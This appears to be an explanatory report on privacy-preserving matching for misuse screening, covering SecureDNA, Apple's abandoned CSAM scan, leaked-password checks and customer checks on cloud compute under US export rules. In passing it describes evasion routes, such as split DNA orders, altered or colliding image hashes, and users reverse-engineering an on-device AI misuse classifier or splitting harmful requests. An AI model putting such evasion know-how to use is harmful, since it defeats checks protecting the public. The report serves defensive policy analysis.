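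Trask later wrote a 2020 paper with Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and others on "structured transparency", which means letting people use information for one agreed purpose and no other. The paper divides this task into five parts, and PSI fully provides only one of them, input privacy, which means computing on data without seeing it. Output privacy concerns what someone can infer from the answer, and a count of matches doesn't provide it when the list has only one name. Input verification is assurance that the data going in are genuine, which a padded list lacks. Output verification would let the provider confirm that the list holder ran the agreed calculation instead of returning random numbers. Flow governance determines who can change the rules, and in the bandits scheme the agencies that hold the keys have that power.

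## Where is private matching already used, and how well has it worked?

Private matching is already used in a few places. Companies that make DNA to order use it to screen for dangerous sequences, and browsers and phones use it to check for leaked passwords and identify unknown callers. Apple designed a more ambitious version, which would have searched people's photo collections for known images of child abuse, but abandoned it after a public dispute.

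### Screening DNA without showing the order

Biologists buy DNA by sending a manufacturer a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Someone could order the genes of a dangerous virus the same way. The material for a poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002, when microbiologists first made the virus from scratch, and now costs less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the US think tank IFP. Many manufacturers therefore compare orders with the genomes of known pathogens before shipping.

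Screening DNA orders against a list of hazards can expose sensitive information on both sides. An order may reveal a company's unreleased drug, and the list would show an attacker what to avoid or, when the threat is new, what to build. SecureDNA, a free screening service that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, was designed to hide each side's data from the other. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes how it works.

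Standard DNA screening software looks for similarity over stretches of 200 letters or more. It flags many harmless relatives of dangerous sequences, so a trained person has to check the results. SecureDNA instead looks for exact matches on much shorter pieces. The manufacturer's software takes every run of 30 letters and every run of 42 in the order, so an order of 1,000 letters contains 971 runs of 30. It also translates the DNA into protein and takes every run of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. If someone hides a virus gene in the middle of a harmless one, some of these runs will still come from the virus.

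Changing a single letter would prevent an exact match, so for some hazards the curators add altered versions to the list in advance. These include the 126 versions of each 42-letter window that differ from it by one letter, and changed protein windows that the curators predict would still work. They then delete entries that also occur in harmless genes, which prevents most false alarms.

Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, need an extra test because many have a separate bottle for each letter. A user could disguise a sequence by swapping the A and C bottles and ordering it with those two letters swapped. For these machines, SecureDNA checks all 24 ways of assigning the letters.

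### One key, several servers

Attackers can guess the items behind plain hashes here too, so SecureDNA uses an OPRF, in which a key holder scrambles items without seeing them. With a single key holder, anyone who stole the key could test guesses against the hazard list and scrambled orders, and screening would stop everywhere if the key holder's machine failed.

The designers therefore divided the key by threshold secret sharing, a method that Adi Shamir, one of SecureDNA's designers, published in 1979. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. In the earlier OPRF example, the list holder's secret power was 7. To divide it among three servers, the list holder can pick a line with height 7 at zero and a random slope, say 3, and give the servers its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, as powers do in that example.

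A thief who steals one point learns nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point. A thief who steals two points can calculate the key. The line rises by 3 between the first server and the second, so its value at zero is 10 − 3 = 7.

The servers can use the key without reassembling it. Suppose the manufacturer sends them 42, the disguised customer number from the earlier example. The height at zero is twice the first server's share minus the second's, or 20 − 13. The first server raises 42 to the 20th power and gets 3. The second raises 42 to the power −13, which in this group equals the 10th power, and gets 12. The manufacturer multiplies 3 by 12 and gets 36, the same number the single key holder returned earlier. Neither server has seen the item or the other server's share.

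Baum and colleagues illustrate their design with five servers, any three of which are enough. Because the threshold is three, the shares are points on a parabola instead of a line. The servers replace their shares regularly, for instance every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them within the same period.

The manufacturer removes its disguise from the result and sends the scrambled windows to a separate database of hazard windows scrambled with the same key. The database returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied", a reply that a manufacturer can overrule but a benchtop machine cannot.

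| Party | What it learns about an order | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The whole order, and whether it matched | The order, and a signed and dated certificate of screening |
| Keyserver operators | The number of windows | The time and number of windows for each manufacturer's credential |
| Database operator | The number of windows, any matches, and possibly whether two orders share a window | The same counts, and the number of matches for each certificate |

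SecureDNA hides the order only from the checking service, because the manufacturer has to read the order to make the DNA. The order can stay with the customer only if the customer makes the DNA on a benchtop machine. An AI company is in the manufacturer's position, so if an outside body checked prompts by this method, the company would still know as much about its users as before.

The checking service also keeps some records of innocent customers' queries, which identify the manufacturer or machine but not the scientist who placed the order. The operators need to count queries because someone with unlimited queries could test guesses until they had mapped the hazard list. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) examined how well this protection worked and found a flaw in the login procedure, though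 it did not break the cryptography. The servers could not tell who was at the other end of a connection, so a corrupt keyserver could pose as an honest manufacturer and use up that manufacturer's queries. Sherman and colleagues built a working version of the attack.

Researchers found a flaw in SecureDNA that they rated as low risk, and SecureDNA fixed it in version 1.1.0. They also found that each manufacturer could set its own query limit in its credential, although the servers now impose limits too. SecureDNA's team replied that its main defense is unpublished monitoring software that raises an alarm when usage is abnormal, so the service relies on monitoring customers' traffic even though it cannot read their orders.

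### What SecureDNA catches

Private matching is fast and cheap enough to screen DNA orders. One processor core at the manufacturer handles about 1,100 DNA letters a second, and screening a typical order takes less time than loading most web pages. Baum and colleagues ran their prototype for about $8,000 a year. They estimate that $50,000 of server hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years.

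To measure false alarms, Baum and colleagues used SecureDNA to screen more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA, totaling 67 million letters, that manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. About 96 percent of the sequences matched nothing. SecureDNA would have denied 0.41 percent, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so they report no random false alarms. They expect fewer than 100 denials a day worldwide.

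That result is weaker evidence for a misuse check. The orders were real, and Baum and colleagues report no sign that any of the buyers meant harm. Many of the denied sequences seemed to come from single customers ordering variants of one gene. The roughly 600 denials were correct matches, but probably none of them stopped a buyer who meant harm, because researchers who work on dangerous viruses have to order those viruses' genes.

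SecureDNA uses exemption tokens for such researchers. A laboratory's biosafety officer signs a list of organisms the laboratory may work with. The researcher submits the token with an order and confirms it with a one-time code or a security key that costs $20 to $30. The laboratory's head, biosafety officer and legal department receive notice of each exempted order, so the record of a sensitive but legitimate purchase goes to the buyer's own institution. Anthropic's business customers asked for a similar arrangement, in which only their own staff would review flags.

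The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security includes SecureDNA in its list of screening tools, and according to Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner*, users of Asimov's gene-design software can run a SecureDNA check from its menu. A reliable public count of the manufacturers that use SecureDNA is hard to find. Many manufacturers use no effective screening. In 2025 the team behind IFP's guide ordered a short fragment of the Ebola genome and received it at a co-working office without having to answer any questions.

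A buyer can also split an order among several manufacturers, so that none of them sees what the pieces would make together. IFP says SecureDNA can screen 30-letter pieces with few false positives, but that split orders remain an unsolved problem, partly because competing manufacturers would have to cooperate to detect them. Work on a shared clearinghouse has begun. A US bill summarized by the advocacy group ARI (2026) would require manufacturers to detect split orders while preserving privacy. AI companies have the same difficulty with users who divide a harmful task into innocent-looking requests.

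In November 2026 the White House issued a policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that screen every DNA order of 50 letters or more with a government-verified tool, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. A supplier whose matching step is fully private could therefore still have to store a file on every customer.

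Lists of known hazards also become outdated, because AI design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently updated screening tools on fragments of such rewritten proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for other approaches. IFP considers the danger less pressing for now, because the few harmless proteins that researchers rewrote this way did not reliably keep working.

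Baum and colleagues expect matching to fail eventually, once enough new designs exist for a given harmful function. They suggest offering protein-design tools only as online services that log hazardous designs, so curators can add them to the list. That would shift some of the logging from the DNA manufacturer to the AI company.

They also propose a way to search old orders without leaving them readable. Someone would store the encrypted orders, and trusted parties would hold shares of each old key, which they would release only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then look for a sequence that wasn't on any list when the customer ordered it. This would restore the ability to search past activity, which a company loses when it deletes its logs, but it would leave a permanent encrypted record of every order.

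### Apple's plan for iCloud photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as people uploaded them to iCloud. According to Hua and colleagues, existing services such as PhotoDNA usually received the picture, hashed it and then deleted it. Apple's engineers wanted to learn nothing about an account's photos until the account held a substantial number of known CSAM images.

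An ordinary hash can't match a resized copy of a picture to the original, because the two files are different. Apple's NeuralHash first uses a neural network to turn the picture into a long list of numbers describing its features. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains how NeuralHash then reduces these numbers to bits. The numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and each bit records which side of a particular plane the point is on. A resized copy is very close to the original, so it is usually on the same side of every plane and has the same hash. Most other pictures are on the opposite side of at least a few planes, so their hashes differ.

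Child-safety organizations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children supplied hashes of known images. Apple planned to put these on every iPhone, scrambled so that the phone could not read them. For each upload, the phone would use the scrambled list to create a "safety voucher", an encrypted packet of information about the photo. Apple's servers could remove the outer layer of encryption only if the photo's hash was on the list. The phone could not determine whether the photo matched.

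A second layer used threshold secret sharing. Each matching voucher gave Apple one point on a curve whose height at zero was the key to that account's vouchers. With the line from the DNA example, two matches would have been enough to find the key, 7, and open the matching vouchers, but the real curve needed far more. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) gives an initial threshold of 30 known images, after which Apple employees would review the account. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the method as a threshold version of PSI.

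Apple put the chance of a false positive at one in a trillion, according to *Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021). That is plausible for accidental matches. If one innocent photo in a million matched by chance and these errors were independent, an account would need nearly six million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. But errors may not be independent, since 30 almost identical shots of the same scene could all match. The calculation also does not cover people who create false matches on purpose.

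Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers extracted NeuralHash from its software and produced an unrelated picture with the same hash as an existing one. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) then showed that small visual changes to an image could make its hash match another image's. It also showed that altering an image could change its hash, which would let an abuser avoid detection, and that a hash reveals something about the picture it came from.

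An attacker could use collisions to frame someone by sending them harmless-looking pictures that match the list. The threshold and the human reviewers offered some protection against this, and Apple planned to run a second hash on its servers to weed out fakes. None of these precautions addressed abusers who altered their pictures to avoid a match. Hua and colleagues point out that a service that receives the pictures can keep its hashing method secret, which makes evasion harder. Apple's design gave up that advantage because the phone had to compute the hash, and anyone could reverse-engineer its software. An AI company that moved its misuse classifier onto customers' machines for privacy would give attackers the same opportunity to study it and learn to evade it.

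### Who chooses the list

Few critics disputed Apple's cryptographic proofs, but many worried about what else someone could put on the list. A government could order Apple to add a protest poster, and a phone that holds only scrambled hashes could not distinguish it from an abuse image. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that scanning on people's devices creates serious security and privacy risks for the whole of society, and that it can fail, be evaded, or be abused. The paper also rejects the claim that running part of the check on the user's device makes it safer.

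Ronald Rivest contributed to that paper and also helped design SecureDNA, so it was possible to oppose Apple's plan without opposing private matching in general. SecureDNA checks DNA that a manufacturer is about to make for a stranger, whereas Apple's software would have checked photos on the owner's own phone for someone else's benefit.

Apple responded with an interview with its software chief, Craig Federighi, and with the document that MacRumors summarized. It promised to use only hashes supplied by child-safety organizations under at least two different governments, and to refuse any government's request to add other material. The mathematics could not enforce the second promise. Cryptographers have since worked on ways to prove that a list contains only what it is supposed to.

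*A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* includes dated notes showing that Apple postponed the launch of its detection system in early September 2021 and later scrapped it. In 2023 Apple said that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings and could lead to bulk surveillance, much as its critics had argued. Because Apple never launched the system, nobody knows how many abusers it would have found or how many would have altered their pictures to avoid detection.

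### Leaked passwords and unknown callers

The largest-scale private lookups cause little controversy. In 2019 Google released Password Checkup, a Chrome extension that warns people when their username and password appear together in a leaked collection. Google had gathered about four billion leaked pairs, far too many to send to every browser.

The browser and Google run an OPRF on the username and password, with Google holding the key. The browser also sends the first two bytes of a hash of the username, and Google returns every leaked entry that shares them, scrambled with the same key. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so the browser receives roughly 60,000 entries to compare with its own scrambled username and password. Google learns the two bytes, which tens of thousands of leaked usernames share, but not the password or whether there was a match.

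Among 21 million logins by nearly 670,000 users, Google's researchers found that about 1.5 percent used leaked credentials. They also found that 26 percent of the warnings led people to choose a new password. Google later built the password check into Chrome. Microsoft added a similar monitor, which uses homomorphic encryption, to its Edge browser in 2021.

Since 2024, Apple has used homomorphic encryption to let iPhone users look up an unknown caller's number in another company's database without telling that company who is calling. The technique is private information retrieval, which returns one entry from a list without revealing which entry the user wanted. If the list has three entries and the phone wants the second, the phone sends encryptions of 0, 1 and 0, which all look random to the server. The server multiplies each entry by the corresponding encrypted digit and adds up the results.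 The sum is an encryption of the second entry, which only the phone can decrypt. The server has to process every entry it might return, because skipping some would reveal that the phone had not asked for them.

These lookups avoid the dispute that ended Apple's photo plan because only the user gets the answer. A person with a leaked password has no reason to trick the check, and Google has nobody to report. An AI company looking for misuse wants an answer about a user who may be trying to prevent that. The password services show that private matching can work cheaply for very large numbers of people, but they provide little evidence of how well it works against users who try to defeat it.

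### Which parts of AI misuse have a list

All of these systems compare data with a list of already identified items. They look for exact matches, or for fingerprints designed to make near-copies match exactly, and each serves one narrow purpose. This kind of matching can detect a few kinds of AI misuse. Users sometimes upload known child abuse images, which AI companies already detect by hash-matching. The operator of a biological design model could screen its output with SecureDNA before showing it to the user. An AI company could also check its customers' passwords against leaked collections, which would address part of the credential theft that worries Anthropic.

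Most requests that break an AI company's rules don't match anything on any list. A fraudster can ask for the same fake legal letter in thousands of ways, and the letter itself may be new. Near-copy detection such as Google's shingles could connect hundreds of slight variations on one jailbreak, but it would miss a paraphrase. To judge what a request means, a company needs a classifier or a person, and both wrongly flag some legitimate users whom exact matching would not.

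Single-purpose checks are also harder to maintain for AI. SecureDNA's curators can define their task as finding sequences from dangerous organisms. An AI company's rules cover fraud, hacking, weapons and much else, and change as new abuses appear. A private check that could enforce any of these rules could also enforce a rule users had never agreed to, which is what Apple's critics feared about the photo list. A company could reduce this risk by limiting a private check to one kind of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but the check would then miss the others.

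Private matching fits identity checks most closely, because sanctioned firms and banned customers have names, registration numbers and payment details, and governments and companies already keep lists of these firms and customers.

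## Can cloud providers check who is buying computing power without building a customer database?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips and often months. Many developers rent those chips from cloud providers, so a government that wants to know who is building powerful models can ask those companies. The usual tool is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a company verifies the identity of a customer, and often of its owners, before serving it. Banks have run such checks for decades. Each check adds a file to a database, with a copy of a passport or company certificate, an address, payment details and the names of shareholders. Private matching can replace only some of that file, because only a few KYC tasks amount to comparing lists.

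### Why governments care who rents chips

Export law is the most urgent reason to check who is buying computing power. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data center in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power sold through the cloud and reaffirmed this in 2014.

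Hacking was an earlier reason for the US government to want checks on cloud customers. Hackers can rent American servers, attack from them and abandon them before investigators trace the account. In January 2021 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications). The EU's AI Act, which is in force, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Both thresholds apply to the model's developer, but the cloud provider that rented out the chips has independent evidence of how much computing the developer bought.

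In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that sell computing power for advanced AI development to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares their idea to money-laundering law, which makes banks check customers because criminals' money has to pass through them. Egan and Heim also noted that a provider can cut off rented computing at any time, whereas exported chips are hard to recall.

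*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and others, proposed four jobs for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records for governments, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. It argued that providers can do much of this without reading customers' code or data. They can infer how much computing a job took, and whether it was probably training a model or running one, from information they already have, such as how many chips the job used and for how long. The proposal therefore keeps customers' computations more private than their identities.

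### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department responded to the 2021 order with a proposed rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, including free trials. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces the text.

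A provider would first have had to determine whether each potential customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. If all of them were US persons, the rest of the rule would not have applied. Providers would still have had to check Americans, because they can only tell foreign customers from American ones by asking everyone and verifying the answers.

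The provider would have collected foreign customers' and owners' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses and phone numbers, along with the places from which they would use the service. It would also have recorded the IP address, date and time of each login. It would have verified their identities, through documents or otherwise, and kept these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers would have had to do the same. Every year, each provider would have told the Commerce Department how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify and what it was doing about them.

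This is close to the opposite of match-and-discard, since nearly all the records would have concerned customers who had done nothing wrong. But the proposal would have let the Commerce Department exempt a provider that ran an approved program to deter abuse. Membership in a consortium developing "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics" would have counted in the provider's favor. The consortium would have shared tools and expertise with smaller providers, which could have tried the methods in a test environment first. Exempt providers would still have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in hacking.

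The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not finalized. The 2023 order that was the legal basis for the training reports has been revoked.

### The rules on chips

The US government has since used export controls to pursue the same customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the government was already attaching KYC conditions to individual data center deals. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China and Macau wrote such conditions into licenses. For these sales, BIS requires the buyer to screen its remote users and the license applicant to list any that are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or have an ultimate parent company there.

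The location of a buyer's parent company had mattered for chip sales since November 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that sellers need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the buyer is.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, applies this test to rented computing. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide significant computing power to companies with such a headquarters or parent. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. Exporters and data centers are expected to investigate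 direct and indirect ownership. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for what counts as significant is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule adds up use across "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one. It also applies if a data center takes on such customers after its chips arrive. Operators that served them before publication have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports. BIS makes claims about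 the legal status of past rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

A different rule from September 2025 extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company in which they together own at least half, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025). Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports that the government suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 after trade talks with China.

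| Measure | Who is checked | Against what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 | All cloud customers, to find the foreign ones, and their owners | Proof of identity | Proposed, not finalized |
| Chip license requirement, since November 2023 | Buyers of advanced chips | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | In force, confirmed May 2026 |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Foreign parties to an export | Half or more owned by listed companies | Suspended for a year to 9 November 2026 |
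| Rule on chip sales to China and Macau, January 2026 | Remote users of the exported chips | Barred parties and eight named countries | Published 15 January 2026 |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Customers of data centers that use advanced chips | Headquarters of the ultimate parent, above 12 million TPP | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

Only two of these measures involve a list of names. The others depend on facts about the customer, such as who owns it or where its parent company is based.

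### Comparing names with lists

A cloud provider can check customers against a public denied-parties list without cryptography. The Entity List, the main US register of foreign companies that need a license to receive controlled goods, is on a government website. A provider can download it, run the check on its own machines and keep no records of customers who do not match.

Private set intersection (PSI) shows two parties only the items their lists share, so it is useful when one side's list is secret. The list might include a company that the police are investigating but have not yet accused, or a customer that another cloud banned that morning. A regulator could also use PSI to audit a cloud's compliance without copying its customer database.

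Exact matching works badly for company names. A Chinese company, for example, can have a legal name in Chinese, several English translations of it and an unrelated brand name. The 2024 proposal called for collecting every name a business customer had used, and a provider could check each one against a list that includes known aliases.

None of this catches a new company. If a blacklisted chip designer sets up a firm in Singapore to rent computing power, the firm will have its own name, number, address and bank account. No list includes any of them, so PSI would correctly report no match.

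Ownership rules are meant to catch such firms, but applying them requires information that neither party's list contains. Under the Affiliates Rule, if one listed company held 30 percent of the Singapore firm and another held 25 percent, the firm was restricted, because together they held 55 percent. The cloud provider's sign-up form would show neither name. Once the provider had the list of shareholders, it could match those names privately and add up the stakes, but getting a complete and truthful list is the hard part.

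### Finding the true owner

To find an owner, an investigator asks the customer for its share register, then asks for the register of each company listed, and continues until only people are left. If a Cayman Islands company owns the Singapore firm and a company in Shenzhen owns the Cayman one, the provider has to follow two links to learn where the parent is. For each link, the investigator has to judge whether the register is genuine and whether the shareholder it names is acting for someone else. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* called this duty to investigate business partners "eye-popping". Encryption would not help with these judgments, because it does not show whether a document was genuine to begin with.

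Even a truthful register may not identify a company's owners. Under the 25 percent test in the 2024 proposal, if five friends each owned 20 percent of a company, none of them would have counted as an owner unless they exercised substantial control over it.

Privacy-preserving methods can limit who sees these documents and how long they exist. The provider could look up a customer in a commercial company database using private information retrieval, the technique iPhones use to identify unknown callers, so that the database operator wouldn't learn who the customer was. It could also leave the investigation to a specialist firm, which would read the documents and sign a short statement, for example that the customer's ultimate parent is not in an embargoed country. The provider would store only that statement, which cryptography can also make anonymous. The specialist would still have seen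 everything, and unless it deleted its copies, it would hold the customer database instead of the provider.

The November rule would fit such an arrangement better than the 2024 proposal did. To tell whether it is near the threshold, a data center needs to know which customers have an ultimate parent in a listed country and keep a running total of the computing it sells to them. It doesn't need passport copies or shareholders' addresses for this. If the threshold counts all such customers together, as the word "aggregate" suggests, the data center also needs to know where small customers' ultimate parents are.

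A customer can also change owners after passing the check, for example by selling itself to a Shenzhen company three months later. Banks face the same problem, and how often they must ask about ownership is still disputed. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal from the US Treasury's financial crime office that would change, among other things, how often banks collect owners' details for business accounts. If a provider deletes the documents after each check, this protects customers if its database is stolen, but they have to submit the documents again each time. A provider that keeps them only has to ask what has changed.

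### Adding up one buyer's computing across several clouds

Thresholds on computing power create a task that no single provider can do alone. Suppose that a buyer purchases 4 × 10^25 operations from cloud A, 5 × 10^25 from cloud B and 3 × 10^25 from cloud C. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, above a threshold of 10^26, but every cloud sees less than half of the threshold or exactly half. Comparing notes in pairs would not help either, as the largest pair makes 9 × 10^25. (Against the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, each cloud would notice the buyer by itself.)

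Cloud providers can use secret-shared addition, a simple form of secure multi-party computation (MPC), to add up their figures without showing them to each other. Pooling their sales records would reveal trade secrets and cover every customer. The three figures are 4, 5 and 3, in units of 10^25. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 104 counts as 4.

1. Each cloud splits its figure into three parts. It picks two at random and chooses the third so that they add up to the figure. Cloud A splits 4 into 61, 27 and 16, which make 104.
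2. Each cloud keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each cloud adds up the three parts it now has and announces the subtotal.
4. Anyone can add the three subtotals.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A's figure, 4 | 61 | 27 | 16 |
| Cloud B's figure, 5 | 38 | 90 | 77 |
| Cloud C's figure, 3 | 45 | 12 | 46 |
| Subtotal | 44 | 29 | 39 |

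The subtotals add up to 112, which wraps around to 12, so the buyer has purchased 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Cloud B received 27 from cloud A but can't work out A's figure from it, because for every possible figure there is a pair of missing parts that would produce it.

The total itself still reveals some information about each cloud's sales. Cloud A knows that it sold 4, so it can subtract this from 12 to learn that its competitors sold 8. If A and B cooperate, they can work out C's figure exactly. To reveal less, the clouds can keep their subtotals secret and feed them into a second joint calculation that reports only whether the total exceeds 10. That comparison takes more computing and more messages than the addition.

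A dishonest cloud can spoil the result. If C waits until A and B have announced 44 and 29, it can work out the true total and then announce 34 instead of its real subtotal, 39. Everyone else gets 107, which counts as 7, and the buyer appears to be under the threshold. The clouds can prevent this by each publishing a hash of its subtotal, mixed with a long random number, before anyone reveals one. But they can't stop C from entering a sale of zero at the start, which gives a total of 9. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) lists manipulated inputs among the things a malicious participant might try. Only an auditor with access to the clouds' invoices could check the figures against them.

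### Why the addition needs a shared identifier

The example assumed the clouds knew that the purchases came from the same buyer. If the buyer signs up as a research company at A, as its German subsidiary at B and through an employee's personal account at C, the clouds correctly compute three separate totals of 4, 5 and 3, none of which reaches 10.

The cloud providers therefore need to use the same label for the same buyer. One candidate is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies obtain so that banks and regulators can tell them apart. Around three million companies have one. A shell company can get its own code, so the providers would have to record each purchase under the ultimate parent's code, which still requires finding the true owner. The private method depends on ordinary KYC for this step, because unless someone reads documents, the totals would be wrong even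 if the computation were secure.

A shared code also creates a privacy problem, because a cloud provider that asks its competitors to add up purchases under a certain code reveals who its customer is. The providers could avoid this by entering a figure for each of the three million companies every time, with zero for those they do not serve. The random parts of a zero look like those of any other number, so competitors could not tell which companies were customers. At eight bytes per company, each provider would send each of the others only about 24 megabytes, but comparing three million hidden totals with the threshold would take considerably more work.

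Training can last for months, so checking a single day's sales would not be enough. The clouds would have to store their parts and keep adding to them. This would create a record, though even two of the three clouds working together could not read it, because recovering a buyer's total takes all three subtotals. A court with power over all three could order them to combine their parts.

Cloud providers bill by the hour, so they also have to convert chip-hours into operations. At full speed, an H100 performs just under 10^15 operations of the usual kind per second, so 10^26 operations correspond to at least 28 million chip-hours. Real programs run well below full speed, so a total that assumes full speed overstates the work customers have done, and some will appear to have passed the threshold when they have not.

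No rule in force requires a sum like this. The November rule sets its threshold by the combined speed of the chips rented in one data center or a linked group. About 760 H100s reach that threshold. At full speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much smaller buyers than the old US threshold for training did. But someone could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies, 2,100 in all, and stay below the threshold at every one. Secret-shared addition would reveal this if the three companies took part and knew who the buyer was.

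Computing totals can also miss what regulators care about. Ansari describes ways around training thresholds, including giving a smaller model more computing power when it answers. By that account, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train in one design might take only 10^24 in another that samples many answers and reasons for longer. Ansari adds that KYC suits a few large customers who commit to long jobs, whereas people who use finished models send huge numbers of small requests, often through software. Cloud providers can't check the use of open models that people run on their own machines.

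### What banks have learned

Banks have dealt with the most similar problem. Money launderers spread their transactions over several banks so that each sees only a harmless part, much as the buyer in the example spread its purchases over three clouds. Banks also have far more practice at KYC. Li and colleagues count about 10,000 businesses in Australia alone that must verify customers and report to the government's financial intelligence unit, which analyzes the reports. The reports cover all international transfers and any cash transaction above $10,000. Banks don't report ordinary domestic transfers to other banks by default, and the law limits what they can tell each other. They also risk accidentally tipping off a suspect.

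Some countries have set up partnerships in which banks, police and regulators exchange information directly. Australia created the Fintel Alliance in 2016, and the UK and the United States have similar bodies. According to Li and colleagues, these partnerships work well against known threats but struggle with complex schemes that leave traces across many organizations.

Li and colleagues propose a private alternative. The organizations would link records about the same person or company without revealing names, encrypt the linked data, run risk models on the encrypted data, and decrypt only the few entries that look suspicious. The researchers rank comparing two agencies' lists of suspects as the easiest task, finding a suspicious pattern of payments across several banks as harder, and training a model on data that no bank holds in full as the hardest. Adding up a customer's computing purchases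 across cloud providers resembles the second task, but the calculation is much simpler because it only has to produce a total. The approach assumes that everyone cooperates in good faith.

A prize competition run by the US and UK governments in 2023 tested how much private matching could add. *Privacy-Preserving Membership Queries for Federated Anomaly Detection*, by Vos, Pentyala and colleagues, describes a finalist. In this setting, a payment network such as SWIFT sees transactions between banks and wants to detect fraudulent ones. It knows the name and account number in each payment order, but only the banks know whether they match.

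Each bank encrypts a table of its account details and sends it to the network once. For every payment, the network looks up the sender in one bank's table and the recipient in the other's. Each lookup yields an encrypted number, which is zero if the details match the bank's records. The network adds the two numbers without decrypting them, and then it and the banks multiply the sum by random factors before the result is decrypted. For example, if the sender's details give 0 and the recipient's give 17, the sum is 17, and random factors of 3 and 8 turn it into 408. A result of zero means both sets of details are right. Any other result means at least one set is wrong, but doesn't show which bank disagreed or by how much.

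The answer becomes another input to a fraud-detection model. Vos and colleagues found that adding it significantly increased precision, the share of flagged payments that were anomalous, and recall, the share of anomalous payments that the model flagged. The competition used artificial transactions, so the result shows that the input is informative and the protocol practical, but not how many criminals the method would catch. Because each bank sends its table only once, the method suits a network that makes queries all day.

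Cloud providers could use this idea for a part of KYC that usually requires paperwork. A provider could confirm with a customer's bank that the payment account belongs to the named company, without requesting or storing a bank statement. The check would detect an invented company that pays with a stolen card, but not a shell company, which can have a real bank account in its own name.

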